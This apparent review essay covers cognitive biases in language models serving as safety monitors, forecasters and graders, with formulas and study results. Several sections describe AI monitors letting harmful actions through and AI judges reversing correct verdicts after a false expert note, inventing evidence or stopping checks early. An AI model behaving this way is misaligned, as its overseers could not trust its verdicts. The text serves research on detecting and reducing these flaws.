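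Models with less of this bias might be useful advisers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the UK and US responded to scenarios involving four biases, including sunk costs, with or without AI advice. The advice could make decisions less biased, but its effect depended on the bias and on how the AI presented the advice.

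A model that correctly advises abandoning a failing project in a story about someone else's money could still persist with a failing approach in its own work as an agent. After hours of work, the agent's context is full of plans and partial results that it produced on the assumption that the approach was worth pursuing, which may make the approach harder to abandon.

### What is at stake for an AI monitor

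An AI monitor has to decide whether to stop another system or let it continue. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the damage that stopping it would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting harmless work. The monitor should intervene when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (C + H). If a needless interruption costs $100 and a harmful action costs $9,900, the monitor should step in whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A monitor with omission bias would wait for stronger evidence, because it would give too little weight to damage that it merely allowed.

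A bias toward "no" is less predictable because its effect depends on how the question is worded. The monitor will let too much through if the developer asks "Is this action dangerous?" and stop too much if the developer asks "Is this action safe?"

Huang found that such biases are largest when the model is close to undecided, and fitted its answers with a curve that can also illustrate a monitor's decisions:

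probability of flagging = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here θ is how dangerous the monitor considers the action, from −1 to 1, m is how strongly it is biased toward "no", and s is how gradually its answers change as θ rises. The sign before m is minus for "Is this dangerous?" and plus for "Is this safe?". Suppose m is 0.4 and s is 0.2. When θ is 1, the monitor flags the action 95% of the time if asked whether it is dangerous and almost always if asked whether it is safe. When θ is 0, it flags the action 12% of the time with the first question and 88% with the second. A test that uses only obvious attacks would therefore miss most of the bias's effect.

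Developers can ask both questions and send contradictory answers to a person. They can also let the monitor state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. When Huang tried this with the moral dilemmas, two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer.

Neither method removes omission bias, because a monitor can be perfectly consistent and still too reluctant to act. To detect this bias, developers could have the monitor review the same money transfers under two rules. Under the first, each transfer goes ahead unless the monitor blocks it, and under the second, each transfer stops unless the monitor approves it. If each mistake does the same harm under both rules, the monitor should let the same transfers through.

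## Overconfidence, hindsight and other biases in forecasting

A monitor that steps in whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1% needs to estimate that chance accurately. Forecasting is useful for studying such estimates because each question eventually gets an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of normative standard.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they rate at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Rain after a forecast of 20% doesn't mean the forecast was wrong, because it should rain after about one in five such forecasts.

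The Brier score measures accuracy one forecast at a time:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six of them happen. The score is 0.04 for each of the six and 0.64 for each of the other four, for an average of 0.28. Answering 50% every time would have been better. Answering 60% would have scored 0.24. The difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is the square of the forecaster's 20-point overconfidence. In general, if a share q of the events happen, the average score for a constant forecast p is

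(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second remains even if calibration is perfect, because a forecaster who gives all ten events 60% cannot tell which six will happen. A good forecaster therefore has to be calibrated and give different events different probabilities.

### Overconfidence and hindsight in people

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of human overconfidence. People can overestimate how well they did, exaggerate how much better they are than others, or be too certain that they know the truth. Calibration tests mostly pick up the first and third, and can't easily separate them.

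Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people are too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Much of it may be a statistical artifact, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely won't fall far enough when questions get harder or rise far enough when they get easier. A replication with easier questions than the original could therefore find much less overconfidence without contradicting it. Neither Many Labs project tested overconfidence.

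Groups of people forecast better than this would suggest. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

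Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In 1975, Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who learned how the event ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had replicated two hindsight experiments from the 1970s, including this one.

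### How good AI forecasters are now

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI systems (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
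|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

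The gap has nearly closed in other comparisons too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

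None of this shows that AI forecasters are unbiased, because the professionals have biases too and developers can correct a model's errors before it submits a forecast. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result to improve its calibration, and limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%.

Such a limit reduces the penalty for overconfidence and lowers the score only slightly when the forecast is right. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 97% reduces this logarithm by about 0.03 if the event happens, but raises it by about 3.4 if it doesn't. The lower forecast therefore scores better on average if more than about 0.9% of events forecast at 99.9% fail to happen.

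### Confidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident about difficult logic problems and about whether answers the researchers supplied were true. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The 9-point average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, as it does for people.

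The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from American life tables. On the 1-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two sets of questions, confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82.

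Most of this error came from the models without extended reasoning. Across LifeEval, the five reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their average chance of being right (54.2%). The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues also found that each additional point of difficulty increased overconfidence by 0.05 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by almost exactly 1 point for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely changed with difficulty.

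Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because the other group included smaller and older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also in that group, yet its confidence followed difficulty about as well as that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Life expectancy is also an unusually favourable subject, because the difficulty is visible in the question. A 1-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one, but a question about an election doesn't show how hard it is in this way.

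*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam recognised the very hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring lowered scores most on problems the models had rated as easy. This could be partly because models have few points to lose on problems they rarely solve. Still, a rule that sends a human only the problems a model rates as hard would miss many of these errors.

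### Leaning towards "yes"

Early AI forecasters gave events too high a probability on average. In a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues that compared twelve models with a human crowd, the models' average forecast was well above 50%, although the questions resolved almost evenly between yes and no. These models are now old, and current ones may not share this bias. The bias also differs from the preference for "no" in moral dilemmas, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

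A small bias is easy to overlook because it barely changes the Brier score. By the formula above, adding 7 points to every otherwise perfect forecast worsens the score by 0.07², or about 0.005. But the bias matters more for decisions that depend on a threshold. A monitor that should intervene when the probability reaches 1% would intervene every time if it added 7 points to every estimate.

Developers can check for such a lean before the outcome is known by asking a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite in separate conversations. If the model gives 60% to "the bill will pass this year" and 55% to "the bill will not pass this year", the two add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one is too high.

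Subtracting half of the excess from each forecast gives 52.5% and 47.5%. This improves the combined Brier score of the two forecasts by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes:

| | 60% and 55% | 52.5% and 47.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.463 | 0.451 |
| The bill does not pass | 0.563 | 0.551 |

If the probabilities given for an event happening and not happening add up to more than 100% on average over many questions, this indicates a lean towards "yes", and a total below 100% indicates a lean towards "no". Forecasts that add up to 100% can still be inaccurate, such as 90% and 10% for an event whose real chance is 50%.

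Newer models seem to do well on the simplest version of this test. GPT-5 almost always passed it in the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%", though he works with a company that builds such agents.

With three possible outcomes, smaller models can still give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, even when their average total is close to it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports a test in which four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-26B, gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which was true. When each option had its own conversation, the totals averaged 100.3%. But rescaling each set to 100% reduced the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 percentage points, so many individual totals must have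 been well above or below 100%. Telling the models to make the three numbers add up to 100% in a single answer didn't work very well either, as the totals averaged 102.6% and the rescaled answers were less accurate than when the prompt left out this instruction.

Consistency tests can also cover conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the things AI forecasters haven't yet proven they can do. Suppose a model puts the chance of a stock market crash at 10% if the Democrats win an election and at 14% if they lose. Its overall forecast must then lie between 10% and 14%, whatever the Democrats' chances. An overall forecast of 20% would reveal an error years before anyone knew whether the market had crashed.

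### Trends and market prices

Forecasters also have to judge how long a change will last. Bini and colleagues tested this in *Behavioral Economics of AI* with a task from research on people. The model looks at a chart of 40 past values and forecasts the next two. It then sees one more value and forecasts again, until it has seen 44. The values follow the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t − 1) + random shock

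where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each value carries over to the next, and μ is a constant. Bini and colleagues worked out which ρ would best explain the model's forecasts and compared it with the true one.

People forecast as if persistence (ρ) were higher than it is, so they expect unusually high or low values to last too long. Three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same mistake. The larger models' forecasts implied a ρ close to the true value.

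This error grows with the forecasting horizon. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10, the best forecast is 5 for the next period and about 0.3 for the fifth. Someone who acts as if ρ were 0.8 would forecast 8 and 3.3, which are 1.6 times and more than ten times the best forecasts. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and only half of the twelve in the study could read charts, so the result is weak evidence about current forecasting systems.

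Market prices and crowd forecasts are a harder case because they are informative anchors, so a sensible forecaster should move towards them. Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made them more accurate. But averaging the human and model forecasts was more accurate still, which suggests those models did not combine the two numbers well.

When a model relies on market prices, it is hard to tell how well it can forecast without them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity on ForecastBench partly because an AI anchored to market prices changes its forecasts when the market moves. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is sound. A program that copied the current price would be as accurate as the market with no other information about the events.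 It would also copy the market's errors, including any bias in the important areas where crowds are poorly calibrated. A fairer test would score the model's forecasts from both before and after it sees the price.

### Hindsight in models

Jhang adapted Fischhoff's experiment for a model, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one conversation, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened, then asked it to set this aside and estimate how likely the outcome would have seemed from the situation alone.

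A person with hindsight bias would give a higher number in the second conversation. The four configurations that Jhang formally tested for hindsight (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings) gave slightly lower numbers on average. Gemini's dropped by 1.9 points at the low setting and 4.0 at the high one. The models apparently overcorrected for hindsight bias.

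The instruction to set the outcome aside explains only part of these drops. Without it, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher, but Gemini's at the high setting were only 0.9 points higher, which still left them below its original forecasts. Jhang cautions that the situations come from a public dataset and that random variation in the first estimates could have influenced the result. Gemini's drops were also smaller than Jhang's 5-point threshold. Jhang cites a contrasting 2026 study by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues, in which models' judgments about patients' medical histories shifted in a way that resembles ordinary hindsight bias.

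### Why models can't pretend not to know the past

Hindsight is a bigger problem when the model learned the outcome in training. Researchers want to test forecasters on past events because waiting for new ones takes months or years. But text from 2025 may include the result of a 2024 election, so some researchers tell a model trained on it to use only what was known before a certain date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and tested them on 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any of the models' training data ended, and the answers to the rest became known only after all of the models' data had ended. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap.

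The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data reached roughly to the end of that quarter, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore seems to come from its later training data, though a comparison of two models can't rule out other differences in their knowledge.

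Partial recall would be enough to produce such a difference. If a model that scores 0.204 without recall instead recalled a third of the answers with near certainty, its average score would be about 0.137.

The instruction fails because it changes what the model writes without removing what it learned. Besides being stated outright, an election result affects how often each candidate appears in the training data, which policies people discuss and which companies they expect to do well. A model can avoid mentioning the result and still assign the winner a higher probability. An outcome stated in the prompt is a single, labelled fact that a model can adjust for, whereas knowledge from training is not labelled. This may be why Jhang's models could overcorrect while those of Li and colleagues undercorrected. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics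 and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When asked to reason step by step under the date limit, reasoning models avoided any reference to later events in 98.8% of their explanations. Yet their remaining gap in Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models, so an auditor who checked only the explanations would have trusted the models with the larger gap.

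Scores on past events therefore probably overstate a model's accuracy and its calibration, since a model that partly remembers the answers can be confident and still be right. Economists have the same problem when they test models on old data. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) notes that researchers have trained models whose knowledge stops at a given year, but that these are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. *Hindcast* (2026) instead replays prediction markets that resolved after a model's release. The model can search only a fixed archive of Reddit posts from before the forecast date, so neither its training nor its searches should contain the answer. The Metaculus contests avoid the problem because the bots forecast events that haven't happened yet.

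### When averaging forecasts helps

Averaging several forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. It does nothing about an error that all of the forecasts share. Suppose each of n forecasts has the same systematic error b, plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and that r is the correlation between the random errors of any two forecasts. The expected squared error of their average is

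b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Suppose forecasts share a bias (b) of 5 percentage points, and their random errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 15. A single forecast then has a typical error of 15.8 points. If the random errors are independent (r = 0), averaging ten forecasts reduces this to 6.9 points, and averaging more cannot reduce it below the shared 5 points. If the random errors are correlated at r = 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error only to 13.0 points, and averaging a million reduces it only to 12.6.

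Repeated answers from one model reflect the same training data and systematic errors, so averaging them mostly removes sampling randomness. Averaging answers from different models, or from prompts that supply different evidence, should help more. Jhang cites work by Matthew Aitchison and colleagues on how the gains from combining AI forecasts depend on the forecasts' diversity and how correlated their errors are.

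Diversity doesn't help if it comes from adding poor forecasters. In the summer contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored only 0.26 below. The larger team probably gained some diversity, but its weaker members hurt its score far more than the diversity helped.

Asking for several estimates in a single answer is an even weaker substitute for a crowd, since the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones already in its context. When the four models in Jhang's test of step-by-step arithmetic gave five estimates instead of one, their average error on base-rate problems rose from 5.1 to 7.8 percentage points. It rose to 10.5 when they also had to give each estimate a weight. An unweighted average of those same estimates was equally inaccurate, so the request for weights must have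 led the models to produce worse estimates.

In the hindsight experiment, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Using the same format, which asks for five weighted estimates instead of one, moved the model's average answer 10.7 points further from 100%. The format introduced doubt about an outcome the prompt had already stated, although spreading estimates over a range makes sense when the future is uncertain.

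## Confirmation bias, deference to authority and order effects in AI judges

An AI judge often has to decide how much to trust a statement in its prompt, such as an earlier reviewer's opinion, which may be wrong. Some judges have tools to open files, query databases and run tests before grading another system's work. People in a similar position tend to look for support for what they already believe, and they sometimes rely too heavily on experts or machines. The order of the options can also affect their choice.

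### How solid are the human effects?

In the classic test of confirmation bias, from 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was only that the numbers increase, but people often tested triples that fitted a narrower guess, such as adding two each time. Only 6 people were right at the first attempt, though 21 eventually found the rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those six averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for each test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

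Testing triples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) notes that the best strategy depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Wason's result therefore shows a habit that hurts people in his task, not a general failure of reasoning.

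Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eight models, testing three of them both with and without reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. In the six configurations that reasoned, two instructions that psychologists had developed to make people consider counterexamples raised the average from 42% to 56%. In the five that didn't, one instruction raised the average from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%. Turning on reasoning made the Qwen3 models succeed more often even though they ran a smaller share of contradicting tests, so success must depend on more than avoiding confirmation bias.

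Forensic science also provides plenty of evidence of confirmation bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those judgments might have changed anyway, since examiners also change their minds without biasing information (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*).

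Stewart and Kukucka's experiment had mixed results. They asked 149 people to compare a photo of a criminal with three other faces, each with a randomly assigned computer confidence score. People rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the criminal than the one with the lowest (4.21 against 3.20 on a 7-point scale). But those who picked a culprit chose these two faces about equally often (34.5% and 33.6%).

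Automation bias, or too much trust in machines, appears in many medical studies, but its size varies widely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a far larger effect among 27 radiologists rating mammograms. When the supposed AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI's first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it.

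People can also trust advice too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, although moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is well meant and independent. Relying on a machine can improve overall accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy in reading medical images rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong.

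Order effects are the least dependable of the three. Fingerprint examiners who received a computer's candidate matches in random order were more likely to declare a match with the print at the top. But these lists normally put the most similar print first, so the examiners may have been trusting what they took to be the computer's ranking. In Many Labs 2, the order in which two countries were named had no effect on how similar people thought the countries were.

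### Four judges and a false expert review

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether tools protect an AI judge from a misleading opinion. Four judges graded AI agents' work on five datasets covering databases, file management, web research, tasks in a computer terminal and software repairs. Automatic checks had already established whether each task succeeded.

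Each judge graded every item three times, and the majority grade counted as its verdict. It then graded the item three more times with a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note contained no evidence. The main measure is the harmful flip rate, the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong when it saw the note.

The table pools the five datasets. "False notes only" gives the accuracy if the judge receives a note only when its original verdict was right. "All notes" also includes the cases where the verdict was wrong, so the note was right.

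| Judge | Harmful flip rate | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy, false notes only | Accuracy, all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note but the least accurate with one. Sonnet's accuracy barely changed when it saw all the notes, because it changed 81 judgments from wrong to right and 78 from right to wrong.

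In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a table. Without a note, the judge counted the rows, checked individual records and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same checks and again confirmed that all 200 rows were there. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed with 70% confidence.

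Reversal rates for single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the 77% comes from only 47 correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may be harder to sway where they can run decisive tests, as in software repair. The results for Sonnet and Qwen fit this idea, but Opus and gpt-oss-120B still reversed 37% and 36% of their correct verdicts on software repairs. Sonnet's rate there may also be low because it was grading another copy of itself.

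On four of the five datasets, notes that falsely reported failure overturned a larger share of the relevant correct verdicts than notes that falsely reported success. On the database tasks, false reports of failure overturned 61% and false reports of success overturned 34%. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% for false reports of failure and 36% for false reports of success. Averaged equally across every combination of judge and dataset, the expert note overturned 31% of correct verdicts, while a much weaker remark that claimed no expertise still overturned 11%.

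### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In one kind, over-trust, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match the note, as in the database example.

A judge hallucinates when it makes up evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the work on the false premise that the files were in the wrong workspace.

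Under-investigation means the judge stops too early. One agent was supposed to analyse a database with 240,124 current salaries but invented 12 records and analysed those. The judge discovered this in 30 tool calls and rated the work 25% complete when it had no note, but it stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete when a note praised it.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips in Opus and 67% in Sonnet, while the two open models had a more even mix. This is probably because the Claude judges usually ran the decisive check and interpreted the result correctly, so fewer of their errors could come from missing or invented evidence. The remaining errors came from giving the note more weight than their own findings. With only four judges, it's hard to know whether this reflects greater capability or something particular to Claude.

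Three AI models sorted the flips, so Brown and colleagues had three people label 97 of them independently. The majority label was over-trust for 73%, under-investigation for 18% and hallucination for 9%. The AI models agreed with the people on 74% of the flips but chose hallucination 26 times, while the people chose it 9 times. The models therefore probably overcounted cases of invented evidence.

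The Claude judges' harmful flip rate was higher in runs with more steps (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), while the open models' rate was lower (−0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for gpt-oss-120B). This doesn't show that longer investigation causes flips, because the judges decided how long to continue and may have spent longer on ambiguous tasks. In the database example, the judge recounted the rows because its findings contradicted the note. Another check is unlikely to help a judge that already has the right answer but doesn't act on it.

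### What the mitigations cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. They also measured helpful flips, the share of originally wrong verdicts that the note corrected.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
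| A second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The simple instruction removed most of the harm but also more than half of the corrections. Whether it improves accuracy depends on f, the share of disagreements between reviewer and judge in which the reviewer is right. The instruction loses 0.18 × f in corrections and prevents 0.13 × (1 − f) in new errors, so it improves accuracy when f is below 0.13 / 0.31, or about 42%, assuming the flip rates stay the same. In the experiment, the note contradicted every verdict and the judges were right about three-quarters of the time, so f was about 25%. A developer with good human reviewers might do better without the instruction.

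Losing some of these corrections may not matter much. Across the four judges, only 33% of helpful flips came from a new and decisive check. In another 29%, the judge deferred and happened to be right, and in the remaining 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had. The instruction might work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of misleading information the judge would see.

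### Confirmation bias, sycophancy or trust in testimony?

Brown and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but the term fits some of the failures better than others. A judge that stops searching when it finds support for the note resembles Wason's participants. Another judge showed a similar bias when it confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files but, after seeing a note, decided that some placements were debatable and scored the work 45% complete. When a judge openly defers to an expert against its own evidence, the failure is closer to automation bias. The judges' harmful flip rates of 11% to 38% are mostly above the 6% to 11% found in medical studies, but the tasks and the advice were too different for a fair comparison.

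Another possibility is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users. Models may acquire it when training rewards answers people like. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. Their accuracy fell markedly when simulated patients expressed biased beliefs, while an ordinary conversation changed it by at most 6 percentage points. Patients are not experts in diagnosis, so respect for expertise is a poor explanation for this result.

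Sycophancy alone doesn't explain why the source of an opinion matters. In another test by Brown and colleagues, Sonnet looked for several types of error in failed work after reading a claim that they were all present. When the claim came from a human expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 38% when the claim came from an earlier AI judge. Both claims appeared in the same place in the prompt, so a judge that simply agreed with its prompt should have treated them alike.

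Trusting an expert more than an AI judge may be perfectly reasonable. Let a be the probability that the judge's own verdict is right and e the probability that the expert's is. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the judge is right is

a × (1 − e) / (a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e)

This is above one half exactly when a is greater than e, so the judge should defer only to an expert who is more reliable than itself on that case. In the database example, the judge was 99% confident without the note. The expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify 70% confidence that the work had failed. Nothing in the prompt supported that figure, so reasonable trust can't explain this verdict unless the judge's original confidence was far too high. Reasonable trust could explain deference in cases the judge couldn't check.

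Forensic scientists have a similar dispute. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the argument that examiners decide more accurately when they know the context of a case. But Bill Thompson's mathematical model shows that irrelevant information can lower the threshold for declaring a match and markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. When an AI judge is given such context, people may also mistake its verdict for an independent second opinion, as they may when it is given earlier scores.

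*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) is a useful starting point for an experiment that could separate these explanations. Its judges compared two summaries with no labels, correct labels about who wrote them, swapped labels, or impressive but meaningless badges. In a further condition, the judges saw swapped labels and then the correct ones. Their verdicts and the reasons they gave both shifted with the labels, although the summaries stayed the same. The labels therefore had an effect, but these results don't show why. The table lists further manipulations and what each explanation predicts.

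| Manipulation | Confirmation bias | Sycophancy | Reasonable trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show how often the reviewer has been right before | Little change | Little change | Better record, larger effect |
| Attribute the opinion to the user or to an outsider with the same record | No difference | Larger effect for the user | No difference |
| Let the judge form an early impression with no outside opinion | Later checks favour that impression | No effect | No effect |
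| Have the judge record its evidence before it sees the opinion | Smaller effect | Effect remains | Effect depends on the evidence |

Several explanations may be true at once, and their importance could differ between judges. The last manipulation is also a possible remedy. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgment first were harder to mislead. Tapwal and colleagues found that labels affected judges less when the judges had to write down their evidence and commit to it before choosing. This step may help less with judges like Opus, which often collected the right evidence but overrode it.

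### Position, length and other preferences

Some biases in AI judges have only weak human counterparts. A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second, which can't be justified when the order is random. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so preferring it is a bias only when the extra text adds nothing.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 such biases in 18 judges, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The table shows, for four of the tests, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. In the "citations" test, the worse answer gained references, and in the "majority" test, the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer.

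| Judge | Length | Position | Citations | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 28.2% | 43.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 7.9% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 3.1% | 19.5% |

These figures include verdicts that would have changed anyway. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, so some of the changes are probably noise. GPT-3.5 had 1,087 verdicts go from right to wrong and 118 go the other way, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

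Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this by sending every original prompt twice. They measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed when they altered the prompt, minus the share that changed when they repeated it. They counted a judge as biased only if this difference was clearly above 5 percentage points. In October 2026, they tested two language models from 2024, five from 2026, and eight decision models, which, like Jev, give probabilities instead of text, for nine biases.

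Position bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 language models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the two older models. All eight decision models still had the bias, although every prompt told them to ignore the order.

GPT-3.5 favored padded answers, but all five 2026 language models penalized padding, sometimes rejecting the better answer because it had become longer. Subtracting points for length, a correction designed for older judges, would make this bias worse.

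Models were also less likely to choose an answer when it included an invented citation. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. If a test added citations only to worse answers, this bias would look like good judgment. However, some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible.

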